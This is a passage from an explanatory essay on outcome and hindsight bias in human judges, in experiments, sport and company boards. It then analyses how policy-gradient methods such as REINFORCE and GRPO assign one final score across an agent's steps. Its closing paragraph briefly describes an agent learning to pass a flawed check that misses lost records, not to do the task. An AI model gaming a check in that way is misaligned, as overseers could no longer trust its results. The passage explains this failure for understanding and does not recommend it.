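Part of that increase could be legitimate learning, since someone who hears that the British won may reasonably conclude that their position was stronger than it looked. Fischhoff therefore asked new groups to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, or to guess the answers of other students who did not know it. Their estimates were still too high, by 9.2 and 8.7 points. They either did not notice that knowing the outcome had changed their judgement or could not correct for it.

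People also misremember their own forecasts. In another study Fischhoff describes, participants estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Up to six months later, they remembered giving events they believed had occurred higher probabilities than they actually had. A decision maker's later account of how risky a choice seemed is therefore poor evidence.

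Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and a *d* of 0.60, and two failures. The case for hindsight bias doesn't depend on these experiments alone, because researchers have found it in many other experiments and real settings over the past fifty years. But the 1975 figures may not reliably show how large the bias is.

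If these figures are roughly right, hindsight bias and outcome bias can add up. On average, learning that an outcome had occurred about doubled the odds students gave it. Doubling the odds of death in the bypass case would make the 8% risk look like 15%, and the average advantage of surgery would seem to shrink from 3.8 years of life to about 2.8. Suppose a reviewer would have rated the decision 1.0 before the operation, and that the rating is proportional to this advantage. Hindsight bias would then lower the rating to 0.74. If outcome bias takes away another half point because the man died, the final rating is 0.24.

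Showing this reviewer the true risk could restore the first 0.26 points but not the half point. Baron and Hershey fixed the odds to measure the second kind of error alone. When nobody recorded the odds, a reviewer is likely to make both errors.

With a long plan, hindsight can also change which step gets the blame. Fischhoff asked students how relevant each fact in the story had been to its outcome. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won gave it 5.8 out of 7, while students who read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. Suppose the database move fails at step 17 because the new server runs out of disk space. A reviewer who finds a disk warning in the log at step 6 will think the agent should obviously have stopped there. But before the failure, that warning may have been one of 50, and the other 49 were harmless.

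Fischhoff argued that this makes it harder to learn from the past. If every surprise looks predictable afterwards, people find little reason to change the beliefs that led them to expect something else.

### Why results sway people

Baron and Hershey mainly suspect that people apply a good rule too widely, treating a bad result as a sign of a bad decision even when they have all the facts. Some participants in 1988 explicitly defended the rule, and most participants in 2023 endorsed it.

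Conscious belief that results should count can't be the whole cause of the bias, because the bias also appears in people who reject that idea. In the 2023 data, the gap was 0.75 points among the 44 people who said results should not count and 1.11 points in the whole sample. The belief may explain that difference, but with only 44 people, so could chance. A habit of judging decisions by their results could produce the remaining gap, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

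Another possible cause is *salience*, how strongly something attracts attention. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, which was already an argument against surgery. In the second experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 41 people to rate the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. When a physician had chosen surgery, a good result shifted importance towards the arguments in favour. There was no significant shift when the patient had chosen, or in the X-ray cases, although outcome bias appeared in all three groups of cases. In the third experiment, the shift appeared for gambles that people took but not for gambles they declined. Salience therefore explains at most part of the bias, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why the shift appeared in only some cases.

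The 2023 replication provides another hint that salience plays a role. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, some raised ethical concerns, mostly that the patient rather than the physician should have made the choice. Among those who read about the physician's decision, 17% raised such concerns after a death but only 9% after a success, even though the physician had made the decision in both versions.

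Some people may also think of luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Someone who believes this has reason to predict that the lucky physician will do well in future, and to let the lucky card player choose again. Baron and Hershey cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1975 experiments, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves. But Baron and Hershey did not test the idea directly, and people who habitually judge decisions by their results would make the same predictions about the physician and the card player.

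Participants may also have doubted what they read. Someone who reads that the risk was 8% and that the patient died may conclude that this patient was in worse condition than most, and that the physician should have noticed. Baron and Hershey accept this possibility but argue that it would still be a bias, because the participants had no good reason to doubt the figure.

But disbelief is unlikely to be the main cause. People have little reason to doubt the odds on a fair roulette wheel, so disbelief should produce a smaller gap for gambles than for surgery. Instead, the gap for gambles was about twice as large on the same scale, though the comparison is rough because the people and stakes differed. In some surgery cases in the fourth experiment, one hospital study put the risk at 4% and another at 12%. If participants were using the result to estimate the true risk, those cases should have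 shown more bias, but there was no significant difference. This test is weak, because a death should raise the estimated risk only from 8% to 10% if the two figures were equally credible.

Aiyer and colleagues tested two further explanations, both based on responsibility, and neither explained the outcome bias. They expected people to hold the decision maker more responsible after a failure, which might have explained the harsher ratings, but participants assigned more responsibility after a success (6.0 against 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7). Participants also held patients more responsible than physicians for the decision.

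The other explanation was that knowing the result changes what people think is normal. Participants who read that the surgery succeeded were more likely to say that most people would choose it (4.0 against 3.8 out of 5). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. That figure may be too high, because participants rated the decision before they answered the question about other people. Someone who has just rated a choice badly may conclude that few others would make it.

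### "Bad decision" and "bad result"

In everyday speech, "a bad decision" can mean one that turned out badly. If participants understood the question this way, they were correctly rating the result.

Baron and Hershey argue that people were rating the decision and not simply its result. Even people who said the result was irrelevant showed the bias, and they must have understood that the question was not about the result. Knowing the result also changed how important people found some of the arguments for and against a decision. Those arguments mattered only before anyone knew the result, so someone simply rating the result would have had no reason to weigh them differently.

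The objection applies more strongly to the recent studies. The rating questions in the 2023 replication and *Twin-2K-500* mentioned only the decision, not the quality of the thinking behind it. Most participants in the replication believed results should count, and all had just answered a question about whether the operation succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this question may have drawn attention to the result or suggested that the experimenters wanted people to use it. Part of their *d* of 1.10 may therefore come from people who thought the result was part of what they were rating. The objection applies less to the *d* of 0.64 among those who said results should not count, but that estimate is much less precise.

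The card experiment avoids the problem of ambiguous wording because, for its main measure, participants stated what it would take for them to let another student choose for them, instead of rating a decision. They became more willing to rely on the student who had won, even when that student had made the worse choice. The money was imaginary, unlike in later experiments with real stakes.

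## Luck in pay, punishment and selection

People who rate a physician in a questionnaire lose nothing by answering carelessly, and few of them judge decisions for a living. People with their own money at stake, or with years of practice at judging, have more reason to ignore luck. Economists have studied people with money at stake in laboratories, and experienced judges in sport and business.

### Paying to punish

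Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, had students play a game in pairs, one as the principal and the other as the agent. The principal starts with $7 and wins another $6 if a six-sided die lands on one of her winning numbers. She begins with one winning number, and the agent, who starts with $13, can buy her up to four more at $0.50 each. The number he buys is his effort, and each purchase adds $1 to her expected winnings (a sixth of $6). She then learns exactly how many he bought and can punish him by taking away up to $4, paying $0.25 for every $1 she takes. Partners change after each of the 13 rounds and stay anonymous, so nobody can build a reputation.

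A principal who cared only about money would never punish, and an agent who expected this would buy nothing. In practice, agents bought about two numbers on average, and principals often paid to punish, especially when the agent had bought few.

In the basic version, the principal also sees the die roll before she decides on the punishment. She learns nothing more about the agent from the roll, because she already knows what he bought. But a win lowered the average punishment by $0.67, while each extra number the agent bought lowered it by $0.36. On these estimates, an agent who bought nothing would forfeit $1.32 if his principal won, while an agent who bought two numbers would forfeit $1.27 if his principal lost. Principals punished bad luck as heavily as buying about 1.9 fewer numbers, a fall in effort of 1.4 standard deviations.

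In a second version, principals chose the punishment before they saw the roll, and each extra number lowered it by $0.57. The paper's introduction calls punishment "twice as responsive" to effort when luck is hidden, but $0.57 is only 58% more than $0.36, and the difference is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08, or 0.13 in a test that allows for differences between sessions). Hiding the roll keeps luck out of the punishment, but the evidence that it also makes principals more sensitive to effort is weaker.

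### Few people choose not to look

A principal who knows that luck will sway her can protect herself by not looking at the roll. Brownback and Kuhn let some principals choose, after learning the agent's effort, whether to look at the roll before punishing him or wait until the end of the round. Looking sometimes cost nothing, sometimes cost $0.25 and sometimes earned them $0.25.

Nearly 90% of participants looked at the roll when looking was free, and 30% paid to look. Only 70% looked when they would have earned $0.25 for doing so. This is odd, because anyone willing to give up $0.25 to avoid seeing the roll should also have avoided it when looking was free.

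Letting principals choose whether to see the result did not make them fairer. In this version, each extra number the agent bought lowered the punishment by only $0.07, much less than in either of the other versions. Principals were also somewhat more likely to look when the agent had bought no numbers or all four, although these cases were the easiest to judge on effort alone. Brownback and Kuhn suspect that principals wanted a result that would justify a light or heavy punishment.

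Agents understood the bias better. In another version, the agent saw the roll first and decided whether to show it to the principal before she chose the punishment. Agents showed 85% of wins but 46% of losses. When showing a win cost $0.25, 64% paid, and 40% turned down $0.25 rather than show a loss. Showing a win lowered the punishment by $0.44, but showing a loss made no clear difference, perhaps because principals who saw nothing assumed a loss.

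The principals did not know that agents controlled what they saw. A manager who knows that her staff write their own progress reports might be more suspicious of good news.

### Judges with no stake in the result

A principal who has just missed out on $6 might punish the agent from disappointment, or because the agent is now richer. To test this, Brownback and Kuhn recruited outsiders online. Each received $3.50 and could pay $0.10 for every $1 of punishment. The roll did not affect the outsiders' earnings, and they remained the poorest of the three players whatever happened.

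| | Principals | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in punishment after a win | $0.67 | $0.28 |
| Fall for each extra number bought | $0.36 | $0.20 |
| Effect of a win, measured in numbers bought | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Looked at the roll when it was free | nearly 90% | 72% |
| Paid to look | 30% | 22% |
| Agents who paid to show them a win | 64% | 52% |

Outsiders punished less overall, but luck still affected their decisions more than the purchase of an extra number did. Brownback and Kuhn estimate that luck had as much effect as 1.4 standard deviations of effort in both groups, though the effect was somewhat smaller for outsiders when measured in numbers bought. Disappointment can't explain the outsiders' bias, so using an independent reviewer who knows the result won't reliably prevent it.

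Another 100 people saw an agent's effort and the die roll from one round, and guessed how many numbers that agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the true average earned $1. Guesses were 0.16 higher after a win, although luck in one round was unrelated to an agent's effort in the others.

Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people treat the effort and the result as two independent clues, when the result adds nothing to the effort. In their worked example, an agent's average effort θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4, and the principal wins with probability (1 + θ)/6. An observer who sees only a win should give θ the probability density

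*f*(θ | win) = (1 + θ)/12,

which raises her average estimate from 2 to 2.44. If she then learns that the agent bought two numbers, she should discard the win and return to an estimate of 2. An observer who counts both clues ends up at 2.06 after a win and 1.94 after a loss. The resulting gap of 0.11 is close to the 0.16 in the experiment, which has a standard error of 0.06.

This mistake seems too small to explain all of the punishment. Seeing one more number bought raised people's guesses by 0.46, so a win changed their beliefs about as much as a third of a number did. But a win changed the outsiders' punishments as much as 1.4 numbers did. Some outsiders may think that an agent deserves less punishment when nobody was harmed.

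### Clients who pay for luck

Luck affects rewards as well as punishments. In a laboratory in Tilburg, 67 students acted as clients and another 67 as their financial advisers. In each of five rounds, the adviser decided how much of the client's 100 points to invest in a risky asset. The asset had a one-third chance of a 250% profit and a two-thirds chance of losing everything, for an average gain of 16.7%. The client saw the amount invested and could pay the adviser a bonus of up to 100 points from a separate fund. About half of the clients also saw the result before they paid.

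| Average bonus, in points | Investment succeeded | Investment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Client paid after seeing the result | 28.8 | 10.5 |
| Client paid before seeing the result | 18.7 | 18.9 |

Clients who knew the result paid nearly three times as much after a success as after a failure. They kept the same adviser throughout, so they had a reason to reward the strategy they wanted repeated. Under the informativeness principle, a result should not affect pay if it adds no information about what the adviser did.

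The second row also helps separate praise from blame, which the 2023 replication of the bypass case could not do. Clients who had seen the result paid about 10 points more after a success, and 8 points less after a failure, than clients who had not yet seen it. These two shifts do not differ significantly, but in an online follow-up with 297 people, good results raised ratings of the decision more than bad results lowered them. People who read only that an adviser had put $8,500 of their $10,000 into the risky asset disliked the decision, rating it 2.39 out of 7. Those who read that the gamble had paid off rated it much higher. Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the result in separate questions, so they are unlikely to have confused the two.

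A third experiment, in Heidelberg, tested whether clients would forgive an adviser who ignored their instructions. Each client chose one of five investment styles, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and the adviser then decided how much to invest. Afterwards the client saw the original request, the amount invested and the result, and sent the adviser one of four messages ranging from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" with the decision.

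On a scale where 0 is neutral, clients gave an average of 1.1 to advisers who had departed from the request and got lucky, and 0.6 to advisers who had followed it but whose investment had failed. After a failure, clients gave less to advisers who had departed from the request (−0.2), but after a success, following it made no significant difference.

The disobedience was not always obvious. Before the investment, clients had said what range, as a share of their money, each style meant to them. An adviser counted as disobedient if the amount invested fell outside the range for the requested style. Nobody told the client, who had to notice by comparing the amount with the request. The messages also cost nothing to send, unlike the bonuses in Tilburg.

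### Shots that hit the post

Nearly all of these judges were students or people recruited online. Professionals have more practice at judging, but their decisions are harder to interpret, because real-life results often reflect things a researcher can't see. If a football coach gives more playing time to a striker who has just scored, he may be rewarding luck, or he may have noticed that the striker was running into better positions. A researcher who has only the scores could mistake good judgement for outcome bias.

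Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, addressed this problem by studying shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar. Of these shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, they explained in The Conversation. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. Journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Fans also rated the scorers higher, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019).

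Hidden information could explain the extra credit only if the coach knew something that distinguished the scorers from players who had shot from the same place and also hit the frame of the goal. A shot that goes in off the post may have been a few centimetres more accurate than one that bounces out. If that reflected skill, the scorers should have been better players in other ways, but Gauriot and Page found no significant difference in average performance between the two groups. Neither better play after the goal nor a better expected performance in the next match explained the extra credit.

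The playing time is better evidence of bias than the ratings. A journalist may be rating what a player contributed to the score, and a goal off the post counts as much as any other. A coach choosing his next team needs to judge how well the player is likely to perform, and whether a shot bounced in or out off the post is almost no help with that.

A lucky goal helped a player most when it was critical to the result of the match and when he was not yet established in the team. A coach knows less about a newer player, so he is right to give each new piece of evidence more weight. But evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1 should not change his opinion much, however little he knew before.

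### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Basketball coaches seem to make a similar mistake about their own strategies. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) compared how NBA coaches reacted to narrow wins and narrow losses. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that the data covered more than 20,000 games, and that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

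The BYU News article *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports a bigger gap, with coaches changing the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a narrow game.

A close loss may still differ from a close win in ways the score doesn't show. A coach might have seen a particular player fail in the last minute, or he might change the line-up to satisfy an angry owner. Lefgren and his co-authors therefore also looked at the opponents' free throws, which the coach's own team can't block. An average team takes about 25 free throws per game and makes 75% of them, so chance alone typically moves its score by about two points (√(25 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 2.2). When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters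 for the next game.

That effect is small, but it would not exist if coaches judged only their own team's play. Price finds little sign that coaches control their opponents' accuracy by choosing whom to foul. The accuracy of a team's opponents is not consistent from game to game, and betting markets do not predict which side will be luckier.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump in line-up changes between narrow wins and narrow losses in the NBA. They also found outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League. The bias has weakened over time in some cases, so professional judges may be able to unlearn part of it. According to BYU News, the 2015 paper's model implies that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season.

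### Luck in firing and hiring

Company boards have more at stake than a basketball coach, and usually more time to think. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), the economist Raphael Flepp compared chief executives whose shareholders had made a small gain in the previous year with those whose shareholders had made a small loss. Executives can't control the share price precisely enough to choose which side of zero the return falls on. The sample covered 1,500 large American companies from 1993 to 2018, or about 28,000 company-years, and boards dismissed their chief executive for poor performance in 2.9% of those company-years.

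Executives with a barely positive return were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs than those with a barely negative one, a reduction of about half. Flepp found a similar effect for companies that barely beat or barely trailed the S&P 500. Over the period, boards paid less attention to whether the return was above zero and more to whether it beat the index. Comparing a company with the index removes market-wide luck, but a narrow miss against the index is no more informative than a narrow loss.

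A negative return might bring bad headlines and angry shareholders, and a board could dismiss a chief executive to calm them even if it believed she had done nothing wrong. The coach of a losing team faces similar pressure. In both cases someone still loses a job because of luck, but teaching the board or the coach about outcome bias would not help much, because they may not be the ones making the mistake.

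Luck also helps executives find new jobs. *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs*, by Amore and Schwenen, studied chief executives whose companies had gained value for reasons outside their control, such as changes in oil prices or the business cycle. These executives were more likely to move to a new company, and they earned more there than others in the same industry. The new employer tended to regret the choice, according to *Study finds that choosing a lucky CEO means bad luck for the hiring company* (2023).

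Early luck can also affect a whole career. Gauriot and Page cite research on young scientists in the Netherlands which found that those who narrowly qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out. The winners did not publish more in the following years, but they attracted much more funding. Later committees may have taken the first grant as a sign of ability. But the grant also gave the winners money and time, so some of their advantage may have come from real help that publication counts didn't capture.

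### Forgetting what chance alone would achieve

In all of these studies, the results add little or nothing to what the judge already knows. A judge can also misread a long and accurate record by forgetting how good it would look without any skill. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, tested this with 1,387 people in China and the United States. In one scenario, an expert predicts the sex of unborn babies, which anyone can guess correctly about half the time.

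Many participants underestimated how often a guesser would be right. Others knew the figure but did not use it when they judged the expert. Hong and Henrich suggest that these errors help useless methods survive. Their scenarios concerned techniques and expert predictions, so the results do not directly show how employers judge staff.

More results would not correct this error, because a judge who never compares the record with guessing would still credit the expert for getting 500 of 1,000 predictions right.

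## How one final score is spread over the steps of a plan

The coaches and company boards in those studies could see some of what a person had done before they judged the result. AI agents often learn from less information. A checker gives the whole run one final score, and a training program makes every step more or less likely according to that score, with no evidence about which steps led to it.

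Minsky considered this approach in 1961, asking whether a machine could give each decision in a task with a million of them a millionth of the credit. He thought it could when the decisions were largely independent, but that machines relying on this method would be weak problem solvers. One early program learned to write short computer programs by reinforcing each instruction in any program that worked, but took about a thousand times as long as random guessing. Minsky concluded that hard problems also need rewards for partial goals. Language-model agents nevertheless learn a lot from final scores alone.

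### The policy gradient

An agent's *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. In a language model, these probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, written as θ. Training changes θ to raise the average return, *J*(θ). The *gradient*, ∇*J*, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises *J* fastest.

The probability of a run τ is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

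P(τ) = *p*(*s*₁) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × …

The average return is the sum of P(τ)*R*(τ) over all possible runs, where *R*(τ) is the final score. Changing θ changes only the probabilities, and calculus gives ∇P = P∇log P. Therefore

∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) ∇log P(τ)],

where E means the average over runs. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. Lecture notes from Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, point out that this is convenient, because nobody knows those terms. The trainer of the database agent doesn't need to know how often the power fails. What remains is

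∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)].

Each ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the change to θ that makes step *t* more likely. The training program lets the agent attempt the task, then raises the probability of every step it took in proportion to the final score. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this method REINFORCE and proved that its average update points along the gradient. Williams also found the method especially slow when one reward arrives at the end of many steps, because it ends up "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

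### What the baseline does

With scores of 1 and 0, this formula reinforces every step of a successful run and ignores failed runs. Subtracting a baseline *b* from the score lets failures count too:

∇*J* = E[(*R*(τ) − *b*) × Σₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)].

Subtracting the baseline *b* does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of the possible actions in any state add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The average of ∇log π over all the actions is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by *b*. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action the agent took. The usual choice is the state's value, or expected return.

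The agent in this example tests its backup in half of its runs. It succeeds in 84% of runs with a test and 76% of runs without one. If a single parameter θ is the log-odds of testing, ∇log π is +0.5 when the agent tests and −0.5 when it doesn't. A positive update to θ makes testing more likely.

| | No baseline | Baseline of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, succeeded | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Tested, failed | 0 | −0.40 |
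| Did not test, succeeded | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Did not test, failed | 0 | +0.40 |
| Average update | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Runs until noise in the average falls to 0.02 | about 500 | about 100 |

The baseline does not change the average update, and it cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of five. The noise in one run's update is still ten times as large as the signal.

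### Eight runs and two successes

A trainer can estimate the value with a second neural network, but that is expensive for large language models. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids the expense. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. The advantage it gives run *i* is

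*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean score of the group and σ is its standard deviation. (This is an estimate for a whole run, and not the true advantage of any particular step.)

Suppose the database agent attempts its move eight times and succeeds twice. Then μ = 2/8 = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each successful run gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO then applies each run's number to every step of that run, down to each fragment of text the model wrote.

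If the agent in one of the failed runs tested a backup and copied carefully before a power cut, both steps get −0.58, the same score as a real blunder in another failed run. A blunder in a successful run gets +1.73 if the agent repaired it or it happened not to matter. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *GraphHCA*. By scoring steps separately, they raised success on simulated household tasks by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO.

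A step that the agent takes in all eight runs gets no net credit, because 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0 (before rounding). This is reasonable for a routine step, since the group contains no evidence of what would have happened without it. But a mistake that the agent makes in all eight runs also gets no net penalty.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that, leaving aside the division by σ, the update is an average over all pairs of runs in the group. For each pair, it multiplies the difference in score by the difference in what the agent did. Eight runs make 28 pairs, and only 12 of those combine a success with a failure. The other 16 contribute nothing because their scores are equal. Within the 12, any step that both runs share cancels out.

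Such coarse credit can still produce large gains. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on household tasks in a text-based simulator. The model succeeded 20% of the time with ordinary prompting and 87% after GRPO training.

### How often a helpful step loses credit

Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 25% to 35%, and the agent takes it in four of the eight runs. The step gains credit overall only if those four runs produce more successes than the other four. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of *k* successes in four runs is C(4, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁻ᵏ, where C(4, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of four.

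| Successes in four runs | With the step (*p* = 0.35) | Without it (*p* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.422 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

The two sets of runs are independent, so the probability of any combination is the product of the two entries. The runs with the step do worse if they have no successes and the others have at least one, or one success and the others have at least two, and so on:

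0.179 × 0.684 + 0.384 × 0.262 + 0.311 × 0.051 + 0.111 × 0.004 = 0.239.

Multiplying along each row and adding gives the probability of a tie:

0.056 + 0.162 + 0.066 + 0.005 + 0.000 = 0.289.

GRPO therefore makes this helpful step more likely in only 47% of groups. It makes the step less likely in about 24% and has no net effect on it in about 29%.

More groups correct this. If the agent doesn't change in the meantime and GRPO omits the division by σ, adding up the updates amounts to pooling the runs. A normal approximation then gives these figures:

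| Groups of eight | Wrong direction | No net push | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% | 80% |
| 40 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

Ten points is a large effect for one step. The careless backup in the 20-step move loses only 3.9 points, and detecting an effect that small takes thousands of runs.

### Why the plain update is right on average

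On a single run, GRPO penalizes a sound step more than a person with outcome bias would. It gives every step in a failed run the same penalty, however sound the step was, whereas most people in the bypass experiments rated a sound decision a little lower when the patient died.

But luck is independent from run to run. Power cuts are just as likely whether or not the agent tested its backup, so over many runs they reduce the average credit for both choices equally. Luck at every other step averages out in the same way. For the plain update, with a baseline and no division by σ, this leaves the true advantage of each step. Replacing *R*(τ) − *b* with *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) in the formula for ∇*J* would give the same average update, although the training program never calculates *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

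Reviewers who all know about the same death can't average out its effect in this way. The results are also useful for training because the program doesn't have the odds, which those reviewers know. A hospital could get a similar benefit by adjusting a physician's standing very slightly after each of thousands of operations, relative to the expected death rate, but not by dismissing her after the first death.

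Unbiased updates can still produce a bad agent. Williams noted that a simple version of REINFORCE can settle permanently on the worse of two actions, even though its average update always favours the better one. Once the agent has almost stopped trying an action, it gets little further evidence about it. Williams compared this to a random walk between two barriers. Suppose each update has a 60% chance of moving the agent one place towards the better action and a 40% chance of moving it one place towards the worse one, and the agent stops changing once it is five places from the start. It settles on the worse action about 12% of the time. Halving the size of each move puts the barriers ten places away and cuts the risk to 1.7%, but the walk then takes an average of about 48 updates instead of 19.

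### What longer plans cost

The update is a sum with one term for each step, and every term is zero on average before the final score multiplies it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growing noise in this sum to a random walk, whose variance increases with each step. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives, under simplifying assumptions, that this source of variance grows roughly linearly. Zhang cautions that length doesn't increase the noise by the same factor in every case, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the steps' terms vary together. Noisy updates can slow training, and according to *The Optimal Token Baseline*, they can also suddenly become very large and make training collapse.

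Long plans also succeed less often, and an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a pass/fail score. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks with *n* sub-problems, where the agent solves each one with probability *p* once it has solved the prerequisites. With a pass/fail score for the whole task, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update shrinks in proportion to *p*^(*n*/2). The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of that ratio, or 1/*p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.8, going from 20 to 50 sub-problems multiplies the runs needed by about 800 (1/0.8³⁰).

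The final score can be more informative even if it doesn't measure individual steps. If the score is the fraction of sub-problems solved, and the trainer still applies it to every step, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n* under some further conditions. Going from 20 to 50 sub-problems then takes 2.5 times as many runs.

Fu and colleagues also trained a small language model on generated maths problems that required reasoning chains of different lengths. They used the same amount of training text for each length and rewarded only the final answer.

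| Length of the reasoning chain | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% |

Training worked well on the short problems and barely at all on the longer ones. On the longer problems, the agent had few successes to learn from at the start, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

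### Too few repetitions

Averaging works only when a group contains both successes and failures, because every advantage is zero if all eight runs fail or all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. A group of *G* runs is silent with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, where *p* is now the success rate on the whole task. For groups of eight, this probability is less than 1% when the agent succeeds half the time but 66% when it succeeds 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent across 215,608 maths problems with known success rates.

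The remaining groups make hard tasks look easier than they are and easy tasks look harder, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. For example, an agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has no successes in 43% of its groups of eight. Its average success rate in the remaining mixed groups is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low on average.

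This matters less than the paper's title suggests. Silent groups would have added nothing to the update, so ignoring them does not change the average direction of the plain update for a task. Yang and colleagues improved results on five maths benchmarks by giving hard tasks more weight, but some of that gain may come simply from learning more from them.

Larger groups are silent less often, but on a fixed budget they leave fewer tasks to learn from. With *N* runs in groups of *G*, Zhou and colleagues found that the average squared error of the plain update is approximately

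*c*₁*G*/*N* + *c*₂/*N* + *c*₃/(*NG*).

Here *c*₁ measures how much the right update differs between tasks, *c*₂ measures luck within a task, and *c*₃ measures the extra noise from estimating the baseline with only *G* runs. The error is smallest when *G* = √(*c*₃/*c*₁), so *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) reduces choosing a group size to estimating that ratio.

### Normalisation within a group

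Subtracting the group's mean score is almost harmless. Because the mean includes each run's own score, the average update in a group of eight shrinks to 7/8 of its proper size, which a slightly larger learning rate corrects. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, however, changes what the agent learns to maximise.

Bay and Yearick explain that, in large groups with pass/fail scores, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* across tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task, instead of the average success rate. A small gain in *p* is therefore weighted by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4.6 for a task the agent solves 5% of the time and 2.0 for one it solves half the time. Suppose a change in the agent's behaviour raises success on the first task from 5% to 7% and lowers it on the second from 50% to 47%. The average success rate falls, but the sum of 2 arcsin √*p* over the two tasks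 rises by 0.085 − 0.060 = 0.025, so training favours the change.

This error is a bias, and it grows with group size. In groups of eight, the hard task counts only about 1.3 times as much as the easier one, because most of the hard task's groups give no training signal. In very large groups, it counts 2.3 times as much. The bias can help. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest tasks while the version without the division stalled. The bias can also do harm, particularly when disasters are rare.

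The original GRPO also divides each run's update by the run's length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified as a separate bias. Spread over 20 steps, a failed run's −0.58 is a penalty of 0.029 per step, but over 40 steps of similar length it is only 0.014. Because longer failures are penalized less per step, the agent may learn to ramble when it is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises trainers to suspect this bias when answers keep getting longer without getting more accurate. Dividing every run's update by the same constant removes it.

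### A biased final score

The proof that the update is right on average applies to the score the agent actually receives. If the database check misses lost records, the average update points in the best direction for passing that check, and more runs only make the agent better at passing it.

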